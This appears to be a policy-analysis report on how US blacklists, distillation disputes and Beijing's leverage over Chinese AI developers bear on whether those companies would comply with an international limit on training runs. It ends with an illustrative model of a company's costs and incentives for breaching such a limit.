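In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu and nine related companies to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which American companies may not export certain goods and technology without a licence (Federal Register, 2025). The department's export-control bureau, BIS, said in a press release that it added all ten because they had advanced China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research" (*Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security*, 2025).

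The legal standard is fairly low. According to the law firm Thompson Hine, officials need only reasonable grounds to believe that an organisation is involved in activities against US security or foreign policy interests, or that there is a significant risk of it. They don't have to show a contract, or that the company meant to help the army. The stated reason would fit a company that built software for the PLA, but it might also fit one whose published research the PLA found useful.

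Zhipu said the US decision to put it on a trade blacklist had no factual basis and would not affect its business much, because it already had the core technology it needed (Yicai, *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*). The listing restricts what Americans may send to Zhipu but does not stop them from using its products. In October 2026, Amazon's cloud business began offering Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model, the Global Times learned from Zhipu.

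OpenAI made its own accusation in June 2025, writing that Zhipu had close contacts with Party officials and more than $1.4 billion of state-backed investment, and was winning government customers across Asia, the Middle East and Africa. OpenAI presented this as part of a Chinese effort to lock other countries into Chinese AI before American companies get there. The state funding is real, and Zhipu's prospectus confirms some of it, but none of these claims shows that Zhipu works for the PLA. OpenAI itself sells AI to foreign governments and competes for the same customers.

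### The Pentagon's list

Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law requires the Pentagon to list "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. Tencent joined the list in 2025, called its inclusion a mistake, and has been trying to get off it. On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had posted a version with both names in February, then withdrawn it within minutes without explanation. The evidence about the two companies probably didn't change much in those four months, so the timing may have had more to do with diplomacy than with new evidence.

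The Pentagon can designate a company as a Chinese military company even if it makes nothing military. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) set out the test in a case that Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, brought against the Pentagon. A company qualifies if the army owns or controls it, or if it is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry. Such contributors include companies based in a military-civil fusion enterprise zone and companies affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which deals with practically every large technology company in China.

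Hesai met that last condition because it had built or planned development centres in two industrial zones, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025). The Pentagon had based its definition of such a zone on dictionaries, and the judge accepted this. He asked only whether "substantial evidence" supported the Pentagon's conclusion, meaning enough for a reasonable person to accept it, even if another reasonable person would not.

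In August 2026 an appeals court reversed the ruling. It held that a company has a right to due process before its listing becomes final, according to *James Tysse Named Litigator of the Week by The American Lawyer* (2026), published by Akin, the law firm that won the case. The Pentagon had listed Hesai without warning or a hearing (Todd (2026), in *Litigators of the Week*). That same month, the court rejected three of the drone maker DJI's four arguments, including one about due process, and sent the fourth back to the lower court, so DJI stays on the list for now (McNabb (2026), in *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*).

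The Federal Register (2026) records the Deputy Secretary of Defense's determination that Alibaba, Baidu and the other companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies meet the requirements for listing. China's government and several of the companies rejected the allegations, according to The Online Citizen's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to Chinese military firms list* (2026), and both Alibaba and Baidu have denied being military companies. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of helping the PLA with operations against American targets. Alibaba denied the accusation, and the newspaper could not verify the memo's claims.

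The listing bars Alibaba and Baidu from Pentagon contracts, which they were unlikely to win anyway. According to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), being listed at first mainly hurt a company's reputation, but Congress has added penalties over time. The Pentagon now also refuses contracts to companies whose lobbyists work for a listed company. In *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a judge compared the label to a scarlet letter. Investors seemed less concerned. Alibaba's American shares fell 1 percent and Baidu's 2.1 percent on the day of the announcement.

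### How strong is the evidence for each developer?

In the table, "weak" means that someone has made a claim without publishing evidence others can check. "Possible" means that the developer publishes weights a military or police unit could use, but no well-documented case is known.

| Developer | Direct military contracts | Military or police use of free models | Official US accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
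| Zhipu | Weak | Possible | Aids military modernisation; copied US models. Denies the first |
| DeepSeek | Weak: one unnamed official | Moderate: reported in procurement records | Helps the army and intelligence services; copied US models |
| Alibaba | Weak: leaked memo | Possible | Military company; copied US models. Denies the first |
| Baidu | None known | Possible | Military company. Denies it |
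| Tencent | None known | Possible | Military company. Denies it |
| Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun | None known | Possible | Copied US models |
| ByteDance | None known | Possible | Mostly about TikTok and its users' data |

The table has no "strong" entry. That is weak evidence that the developers lack close military or security ties, because the PLA would keep its most sensitive contracts secret. But it means a treaty partner can't use public sources to sort these developers into military and civilian ones. The highest grade is DeepSeek's "moderate", for something DeepSeek may not have known about or been paid for.

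### One practice, two descriptions

Developers often train a model partly on the answers of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" since at least late 2024, in breach of the American companies' terms of use. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls the practice the core of the six companies' AI development. Anthropic had accused three of the six in February.

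The agencies describe mostly commercial benefits, since copying saved the companies time and money. But they present the practice as a threat to American technological leadership, and want the government, industry and allied countries to respond together. They say only that Beijing "likely" knew about the copying, which falls well short of saying that it ordered it. Knowing without ordering would be closest to the regulator who looked away in the case of the unannounced training run.

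The agencies say that DeepSeek copied a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then their dates are wrong. This inconsistency doesn't refute the main accusation, which Anthropic's earlier complaint supports. However, the agencies may have relied on Anthropic's own records, in which case the accusation and the complaint are not independent evidence.

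China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) translates the reply in full. The ministry called distillation a "normal technical and commercial issue" and the accusation baseless. It objected that security agencies were interfering in ordinary business on behalf of a few companies, and that those companies' user agreements unfairly exclude whole regions. It also said that American companies distil Chinese models extensively.

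Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta had used Alibaba's Qwen, among other models, to train a system of its own, according to the Global Times. This is some evidence that the practice is common. It is weaker evidence that the Chinese companies were entitled to do it, because Alibaba lets others use Qwen, while the American developers forbid this use of their models.

Each government's description suits the response it wants. If the copying is a commercial matter, the American companies can close accounts or sue and Washington has no reason to punish anyone, but sanctions are reasonable if it is a security matter. The known facts fit both descriptions, since the copying cut the Chinese companies' costs and helped China to catch up. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that each country wants to keep the other from gaining a technological chokepoint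 over it (Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development*). If she is right, commercial and security matters are hard to separate because both governments will treat a company's dependence on foreign technology as their own problem.

Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called the matter commercial but promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. This is good evidence that the state will defend these companies' business interests, but no evidence that it told them to copy anything. Since Beijing regards distillation as legitimate, it would have no reason to police the practice unless an AI agreement counted it towards a training limit.

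## When commercial interest and state policy conflicted, which prevailed?

Distillation benefits both the developers and Beijing, so the dispute over it is not evidence of whose interests take priority. The same is true of DeepSeek's work on Huawei chips. Commercial and state motives can be distinguished only when a company and officials want different things and one of them has to give something up.

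Most conflicts that become public, though, involve a foreign company or a regulator that wants to make an example of someone, so they are not a random sample. A company that drops a plan after a phone call from officials leaves no public record, so the public cases may understate Beijing's influence. They may also overstate it, because companies don't advertise that they ignored a rule or got an exception.

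### The platform campaign

In autumn 2020 Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, was preparing to sell at least $34 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been the largest listing in history. Ant arranged consumer loans on a huge scale but kept only about 2 percent of them on its own books, so banks would bear nearly all the losses if borrowers defaulted. Financial regulators wanted Ant to carry more of the risk. On 24 October Ant's founder, Jack Ma, criticised the regulators in a speech and accused Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops. Regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, two days before trading was due to start.

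In December 2020 the market regulator opened an investigation into Alibaba for forcing merchants not to sell on rival sites. Less than four months later, it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), or 4 percent of Alibaba's 2019 sales in China. Alibaba accepted the fine.

The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York in June 2021, although the Cyberspace Administration had reportedly suggested a delay. Within days the regulator removed its app from Chinese app stores. Didi could not sign up new users for about eighteen months, left the New York exchange and paid a fine of 8 billion yuan.

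In *High Wire* (2024), the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang explains the campaign against the platforms as part of a cycle. For years officials left the platforms largely alone, partly because the leadership valued their growth, and risks built up. When the leadership signalled that it had changed its mind, agencies competed to look strict, and together they did more damage than any of them intended. Technology shares collapsed as the economy weakened, and in spring 2022 the leadership promised to wind the campaign down.

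The companies gave way within days or months, while Beijing took about a year and a half to relent. It seems to have responded more to the economic damage than to the companies' arguments, and it did not reverse its earlier actions. In July 2023 Ant paid a fine of about 7 billion yuan to close its case, and a share buyback that month valued it at roughly a quarter of what investors had expected in 2020.

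### The chatbot rules of 2023

Companies did better with China's first rules for chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration's draft of April 2023 required generated content to be "true and accurate", which no developer of language models can guarantee. If a chatbot produced banned content, its provider would have had three months to retrain the model to prevent it from happening again.

Chinese companies and scholars criticised the draft, and the final rules, released in July, dropped the three-month deadline. They instead required providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, a duty companies could meet. The final rules also added the exemption for models that companies don't offer to the public. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points to the rules' promise of "equal emphasis on development and security".

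It is hard to say how much the companies were responsible for softening the rules. The Cyberspace Administration wrote the draft alone, but seven agencies signed the final version, including the planning and science ministries, whose job is to promote industry. These ministries may have wanted milder rules regardless of what the companies thought. The regulator dropped demands that were technically impossible but kept the politically important ones, including content controls and registration before launch.

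### Nvidia's chips

Nvidia supplied about 95 percent of China's advanced chips before the American export controls tightened, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Chinese developers still want Nvidia's chips because Huawei and the other domestic makers can't produce enough, but Beijing wants them to buy Chinese chips. In 2025 it told them to stop buying the chips that Nvidia made for China, claiming that Chinese chips were now as good, according to a Tom's Hardware article reposted by SoylentNews.

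In December 2025 Donald Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a considerably more powerful chip. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly wanted more than 200,000 each. Chinese companies ordered over 2 million for 2026, but Nvidia had only about 700,000 available (Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Gains Pre-Market* (2026)).

Beijing was slow to approve purchases of Nvidia chips. In late January it approved more than 400,000 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, but had not yet settled the conditions. Bloomberg had expected one condition to be that buyers also purchase Chinese chips. Liu reports that DeepSeek also received conditional approval, so even the developer known for its work with Huawei seems to have wanted Nvidia's hardware.

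By mid-May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had not delivered any. A source told Reuters that the buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, partly because of an unexplained change on the American side. Another possible reason is that Beijing reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities in the chips, which had to pass through the United States so that Washington could collect its 25 percent of the sales (Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). Trump said that the Chinese had refused because "they want to develop their own" (Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*).

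In July Beijing was reportedly ready to allow limited purchases. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said it wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. The first H200 chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, eight months after Trump's decision. Officials granted import licences case by case, and most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In practice that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run the chips (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*).

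By mid-November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Reuters figures cited in Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). If Alibaba and ByteDance are among those companies, each got about a twentieth of what it wanted. Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips to China without saying why.

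Even without Beijing's restrictions, Washington's cap of 75,000 chips per buyer, later reportedly 100,000, would have kept Alibaba and ByteDance well below their orders. But the companies could have had several times more of these chips than Beijing let in. The restrictions gave Chinese chipmakers a bigger market, and they held 41 percent of domestic AI chip sales by May, according to IDC figures in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*.

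### Ways around the rules

Some developers trained their models on Nvidia chips rented in data centres abroad. This avoided the American limits, and Beijing's import rules don't seem to have prevented it. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such remote access could supply about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027. Washington restricted remote access on 16 November 2026. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay his company's next models.

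Smuggling chips into China breaks American law. On 23 November Washington put seven South-East Asian companies on its Entity List because of the risk that they would divert chips to unauthorised users. They included Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, and Megaspeed, a cloud company that American officials were already investigating. The rule did not describe any specific violation by Apex, and Alibaba denies any (Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*). Even if smuggling were proven, it would show only that Chinese companies will break a foreign rule to get computing power, which is little evidence of whether they would defy Beijing.

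There is one hint that developers may have broken Chinese rules. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) cites a Gizmodo report from September that the Cyberspace Administration was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on suspicion of passing users' requests to Anthropic's Claude. If the suspicion is correct, both companies took a commercial shortcut that sent Chinese data to an American competitor.

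### Meta and Manus

Manus makes an AI agent rather than frontier models, but it gave Beijing the clearest choice between a private deal and a state aim. Its Chinese founders had moved the company to Singapore. *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* (Small, 2026) reports that Manus reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue eight months after launching its product. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion.

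Founders call relocating to Singapore "Singapore-washing", and many hoped it would prevent interference from both Beijing and Washington. But Manus's developers had worked in Beijing and Wuhan, which gave Chinese regulators a reason to treat its technology as Chinese (IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*). Several agencies began reviewing the sale to Meta in January 2026. In March they barred two of the founders from leaving China. On 27 April the planning ministry ordered the parties to cancel the deal, which had already closed.

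After China ordered Meta to reverse its acquisition of Manus, Meta cut its operational and data ties with the company by 12 June, as Lee (2026) reported in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*. On 11 August Manus announced that it would be independent again and that some users might lose their data (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026)). A person briefed on the ministry's thinking had expected otherwise, telling the Financial Times that completed deals are hard to unwind and that the order was therefore mostly a warning to others and a source of leverage before Trump's summit with Xi, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

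Beijing took fifteen weeks to reverse the completed sale of a Singaporean company to an American one. Its leverage over the two founders probably helped, since Chinese officials had little direct power over a company registered in Singapore. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, expects founders to conclude that "if you start in China, you stay in China".

### Staff and foreign money

In The Wire China, Zhang compares the state to a platform that uses strict exit controls to protect its lead. The order against Manus was one such control, and others apply to a developer's staff and its foreign investors.

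In March 2025 Chinese officials advised leading AI founders and researchers not to visit the United States. By May 2026 some, including people at Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed permission for any trip abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. State-owned companies have long held their executives' passports, but Beijing had rarely imposed similar controls at private ones. It chose people based on their work's importance to the country as well as their rank. In late September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some executives also needed permission to travel abroad.

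The government has confirmed only part of this. On 15 September it published rules that let it stop citizens from leaving if it thinks they endanger the country's industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Reports of lists of individual AI staff rely on anonymous sources. No developer is known to have objected, though the restrictions make it harder to hire anyone who might want to work abroad later.

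The limits on foreign money are less well documented. IBTimes UK relays a report that American investors now need Beijing's approval to put capital into Moonshot, StepFun or ByteDance. In June Beijing tightened its rules on overseas deals involving Chinese technology, data or investors, and it has investigated other start-ups that moved abroad (Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*). StepFun had already dismantled its offshore structure under pressure. These rules probably had little effect on the best-known developers in 2026 because they could raise money at home, as DeepSeek's funding rounds showed, but they may affect lesser-known young companies more.

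### Open weights

A limit on publishing weights would affect nearly the whole industry. In mid-2026, Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu attended Commerce Ministry meetings about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, whether open or closed, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Alibaba's decision that spring to keep its best model closed looked like its own strategy, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu kept publishing theirs, though some people suspected that officials were behind it (Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*).

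On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. Companies would need a licence to export the core technology, including the weights, of any model that took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and use. The ministries would ban some exports outright, such as exports of models trained on data that the state classes as "core".

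The first of these thresholds matches the one in the hypothetical agreement on training runs. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs so far had used about a fifth of that amount. The size threshold matters sooner because four Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, already exceed 2 trillion parameters. Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion.

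The Commerce Ministry gave safety reasons for the proposal, including misuse against critical infrastructure and the need to keep AI under human control. But weights that are already public would fall outside the controls, and open-source exports could get automatic licences (The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026)). ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public weights gives companies a reason to publish their largest models before the rules take effect.

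Only the registration requirement is in force. Since 16 October, a company has had to register with the ministry before transferring any of the listed technologies abroad. Licensing a model's weights to a foreign customer counts as a transfer, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The scope of the requirement was still unclear on 20 November, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), and the controls themselves were still a draft on 3 December (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026)).

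In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Colville asks whether the automatic licences will be mere paperwork or a new way to control open-source AI. That depends on how officials use them. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the proposal as a reminder that Beijing can cut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so now.

### Who gave way?

| Conflict | What companies wanted | What officials wanted | Instrument | Who gave way, and how fast | Cost to companies |
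|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant's listing, 2020 | To raise $34 billion | Less lending risk, more control | Summons, suspended listing | Ant, within days | The listing and most of its expected value |
| Alibaba's merchants, 2021 | Exclusive sellers | Competition, tamer platforms | Antitrust fine | Alibaba, in under four months | 18.2 billion yuan |
| Didi's listing, 2021 | New York investors | Delay over data security | Informal advice, then removal from app stores | Didi, after defying the advice | 8 billion yuan and eighteen months without new users |
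| Chatbot rules, 2023 | Duties they could meet | Control of content | Draft regulation | Officials, in part, within three months | Registration and filtering remained |
| Nvidia H200 chips, 2026 | Hundreds of thousands of chips | Sales for Chinese chips, security | Informal guidance, import licences | Companies; officials relented a little after eight months | Most of the chips they ordered |
| Manus, 2026 | A sale for over $2 billion | To keep the technology | Investment review, exit ban | Manus and Meta, fifteen weeks after the order | The sale |
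| Staff travel, 2025–26 | Free movement | No leaks of know-how | Advice, then required approval | Companies, with no known resistance | Harder recruitment |
| Foreign capital, 2026 | Foreign investors and offshore structures | Control over who owns AI companies | Approval rules, pressure | StepFun at least, within months | Probably small for the best-known |
| Open weights, 2026 | To publish freely | Control of the best models | Registration, draft licences | Undecided | Little so far |

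In the nine conflicts that became public, officials who insisted prevailed because they controlled something the company or its founders could not do without, such as permission to list shares, a place in the app stores, an import licence or the right to leave the country. They didn't need to own the company. These cases can't show how often Beijing wins, since they are only the ones that happened to become public. After Manus, though, few people would believe Beijing if it claimed it couldn't stop a training run it knew about.

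It is less certain that the state would know about a conflict. Ant's listing and Meta's purchase were public, and imported chips pass through customs, but officials may not learn of a training run in a Chinese data centre before the developer releases the model.

Beijing has also been willing to cost its companies a great deal of money, but in each of these cases it did so for its own aims, not to keep a promise to another country. It tended to relent when the damage spread beyond a few companies, as it did in 2022 when the whole economy was weak. Zhang's cycle suggests that Beijing might enforce a training limit unevenly, neglecting it for long periods and then suddenly cracking down.

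Beijing's chip restrictions come closest to a limit on training, because they took away computing power that developers would have used for larger models. Beijing kept the restrictions in place for months even though they somewhat hurt China's AI industry, then loosened them slightly to make training easier. A training cap would hurt the same developers without benefiting Chinese chipmakers.

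## Does the distinction between profit and security apply in China?

Analysts disagree about whether a Chinese company's own motives matter much to a treaty partner if officials usually prevail once they insist. They differ partly because some study the Party's reach into companies, others study how the companies compete, and others start from what the Chinese government means by "security", which covers much more than defence.

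### Companies as arms of the Party

"China Inc." was an older nickname for the state-owned giants that planners in Beijing supposedly directed. *From “China Inc.” to “CCP Inc.”* (Blanchette, 2020) proposes the second name for the system that has grown up under Xi Jinping, which includes private and part-private companies as well as state-owned ones, all with a Party presence. Blanchette thinks it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to say where the Party's influence ends and a company's autonomy begins. An article in Lawfare describes AI in similar terms, saying that once Beijing has decided a technology is strategic, it pushes companies, banks, research institutes and local governments in the same direction.

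The best argument that the distinction doesn't apply in China is that Chinese companies can support each other in ways that ordinary competitors can't. In 2017 the agency that holds the central government's companies directed nine of them to put more than $1 billion into the shipping group COSCO, which wanted to buy 20 ships. COSCO also controls the Greek port of Piraeus, where Huawei won the contract to replace the computer network. If AI worked like this, a state bank or a phone company might quietly cover a fine that a treaty partner imposed on DeepSeek.

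But COSCO belongs to the state, and nobody has documented anything similar for a frontier AI developer. At DeepSeek, Liang Wenfeng kept almost all the votes even after the national AI fund invested. The people who run Chinese AI don't look much like Party appointees either. WireScreen reviewed a list of 52 leading figures in the industry as of February 2025 and found seven Party members, one of them a chief executive and the rest officials and laboratory directors. Party membership isn't always public, so the true number may be higher. Sixteen of the 52 had worked at Microsoft.

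Blanchette is also more careful than many who borrow his phrase. He describes an ecosystem rather than a chain of command, and writes that a growing number of companies pursue goals that diverge from Beijing's or clash with them. CSIS's *CCP Inc.*, the closing report of a project on the same subject, goes further, describing a system that can compete abroad as a "well-resourced group of coordinated actors". That may be fair for ports and railways, but the price war in language models is strong evidence against close coordination there.

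### A market that Beijing depends on

David Lin, a former CIA analyst, states the opposite view most clearly in *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026), where he calls the behaviour of Chinese AI companies "state-enabled but market-conditioned". He means that the state supplies money and opportunities, but the companies mostly do what they must to survive their competitors. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut theirs within days. Provinces compete too. Anhui's AI plan cites rival regions, but not national security, as a reason for its spending.

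Registration filings provide some quantitative support for this view. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, analysed more than 6,000 filings up to November 2025 and found that private companies had consistently led in both building and deploying models since 2023. State-owned companies had filed only a few models each: three for China Mobile, five for China Telecom and seven for the computer maker Inspur. Universities and public bodies mostly built specialised tools, such as a model for civil engineers.

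The state therefore has few substitutes for the private developers. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, concludes that Beijing's AI strategy increasingly depends on private companies to put advanced AI to industrial use. The Wire China reports no sign of a huge state project to build AGI like the Manhattan Project. It also cites an April 2025 law that promises private businesses stronger protection of their rights, though it is too early to know whether officials will respect it. Cheng and Lim also find that the state mostly steers AI companies indirectly.

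The filings identify model developers but don't show who decides what they build. They cover only services for the Chinese public, so they omit military work and internal research, where one would expect to find a state order. They also list DeepSeek's whole family of models as a single entry, so they can't show how quickly a developer is scaling up.

Lin doesn't think the companies' freedom will last. He expects Beijing to let them compete and then pull the winners towards the state. His example was DeepSeek, because in early June 2026 the national AI fund was reportedly about to lead the company's first funding round. A few weeks later the fund turned out to be a very small investor, so DeepSeek has so far fit Lin's main argument better than his warning. Manus, which Beijing forced Meta to give up, is a much better example of the warning.

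### Party-state capitalism

In ordinary state capitalism, a government owns companies and uses them to develop the economy. Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai argue in *Party-state capitalism in China* that China has moved to a system that puts the Communist Party's political survival before development. The Party still uses ownership and industrial policy, but it increasingly disciplines private capital too, and it expects entrepreneurs to follow its line. The Party has less need to own a company if the owner already avoids anything that might alarm it.

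The stock market crash of 2015 shows the difference in aims. That summer, state funds bought more than 1.3 trillion yuan of shares in Shanghai and Shenzhen to stop a panic that could have turned into a political problem, rather than to invest in promising companies.

Private companies have also taken on work that one might expect a state to do itself. Private entrepreneurs founded Hikvision and Dahua, China's largest makers of surveillance cameras, and public bodies are their main customers. During the pandemic, Alipay and WeChat served the state while protecting their own businesses by running the health codes that decided whether a person could enter a shop or take a train.

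The best evidence that the Party can influence companies without owning them comes from foreign firms. On 12 January 2018 Marriott apologised because a customer survey had listed Tibet, Hong Kong and Taiwan as countries. Delta Air Lines and the clothing chain Zara apologised the same day for similar mistakes on their websites. The Party had no cells in their headquarters and no shares to vote. The companies wanted to keep selling in China, so their profit motive produced the result the Party wanted. A Chinese developer with nearly all its customers in China has much more reason to behave this way.

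The theory's weakness is that political survival can explain almost any decision after the fact. The Party may have stopped Ant's listing because a huge private lender threatened its control, and relaxed its campaign against the platforms in 2022 because a weak economy also threatened that control. It isn't clear what the theory predicts about an AI agreement, because the Party might fear an uncontrollable AI system more than it fears falling behind, or the reverse. Researchers can also count Party cells much more easily than they can find out whether one ever changed a company's decision.

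Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai (2022) argue in *China's Political Economy and International Backlash* that changes in China's economic system have produced a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. Foreign governments see the Party entering private companies and restrict those companies. This could easily happen in AI. When Washington cuts a Chinese developer off from American chips, the developer needs Chinese chips and probably more help from officials. A treaty partner that treated every Chinese developer as an arm of the state could therefore bring those developers under more state influence.

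### When economic strength counts as security

Some analysts think the Chinese state itself does not treat profit and security as separate. They base this on comprehensive national security, a doctrine Xi introduced in 2014 that extends security from defence to the economy, technology, culture and politics.

China wrote the doctrine into law the next year. Article 2 of the *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), in DigiChina's English translation, defines national security as the absence of danger to the regime, sovereignty and territory, and also to the people's welfare and the "sustained development of the economy and society". Article 3 makes political security the "foundation" and economic security the "basis", and places military security after them, grouped with cultural and social security.

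Several other articles bear directly on AI developers:

- Article 11 gives companies, like citizens and state bodies, a duty to safeguard national security.
- Article 12 provides for state awards to organisations that make outstanding contributions, and Article 13 for legal liability if they neglect their duties.
- Article 24 commits the state to developing key technologies that are "indigenous" and "controllable".
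- Article 59 sets up security reviews of foreign investment, core technologies and IT products.

On this definition, a training run that helped Alibaba catch up with OpenAI would serve national security even if Alibaba only wanted to sell cloud computing. The same applies to sales. In 2025 Beijing treated Nvidia's chips as a threat and purchases of Chinese chips as a contribution to self-reliance, though to a buyer they were just two products. According to Lin, Beijing's cancellation of the Manus sale was the first time it had used a foreign-investment security review to undo a completed acquisition.

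Later official texts also link development to security. In a white paper on national security, the Chinese government (2025) called security the "cornerstone" of China's modernisation. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025) notes in a commentary that the white paper presents a failure to develop as a threat to national survival, and security as a condition for further development. By this reasoning, a treaty that slows AI could also endanger the nation.

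This is a strong argument against asking whether "China" broke an agreement for profit or for security, since many officials would reasonably answer that it did so for both. The argument is much less useful for predicting what China will do, because a doctrine that counts nearly everything as security doesn't rank the goals officials still have to choose between. Restricting Nvidia chips strengthened one part of China's technology industry and weakened another, and Beijing later loosened the restrictions a little. Article 8 of the law requires security work to be "coordinated with economic and social development", which would be unnecessary if the two never conflicted.

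The United States has also defined security broadly. Donald Trump's first administration declared in its 2017 security strategy that economic security is national security. The Chinese government says in its white paper that it opposes "overstretching" the concept of national security and using it to justify coercion. This is probably aimed at American export controls, but a treaty partner could cite the statement if Beijing invoked security to excuse a breach.

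The doctrine also doesn't remove the company's own interests. If MiniMax pays a fine, its shareholders lose money, however Beijing classifies the model. An analysis therefore needs a way to combine the company's calculation with the state's.

### The company's calculation

Suppose that a company is deciding whether to exceed a training limit. It will do so if

G + S > p × F + R

- G is what the company gains in the market from the larger model.
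- S is any reward from the state, such as money, cheap computing or contracts.
- p is the chance that the company suffers a punishment under the agreement.
- F is the size of that punishment.
- R is the cost of official displeasure, which could be a lost licence, a cancelled listing or a ban on leaving the country.

The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how the terms interact. The unit could be a million or a billion dollars.

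| Situation | G | S | p × F | R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials reward the breach | 10 | 6 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | 0 | 16 against 6: exceeds the limit |
| Officials do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | 0 | 10 against 6: exceeds the limit |
| Officials oppose the breach | 10 | 0 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | 15 | 10 against 21: complies |
| Officials reward it, but partners triple the fine | 10 | 6 | 0.3 × 60 = 18 | 0 | 16 against 18: complies |
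| The same, but the state repays the fine | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 16 against 0: exceeds the limit |

In the first and third situations, the company has the same customers, the same model and the same chance of a fine. Only the behaviour of officials differs, and it decides whether the company breaks the agreement. An accountant would record the state's reward as income in the first situation, so the company could truthfully say that it exceeded the limit for profit. But state policy produced part of that profit. Officials set S and R directly. They also influence G, because they decide whether a chatbot may go on sale and how many hospitals and city governments buy AI, and p, because foreign partners would depend partly on Chinese inspectors to find a breach.

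The fine, F, is the main thing treaty partners control. In the first situation, it would have to exceed 16 ÷ 0.3, or about 53, to deter the company. Without the state's reward, about 33 would be enough. Each extra unit of reward raises the required fine by about 3.3 units, because the company pays the fine only three times in ten but keeps the reward every time.

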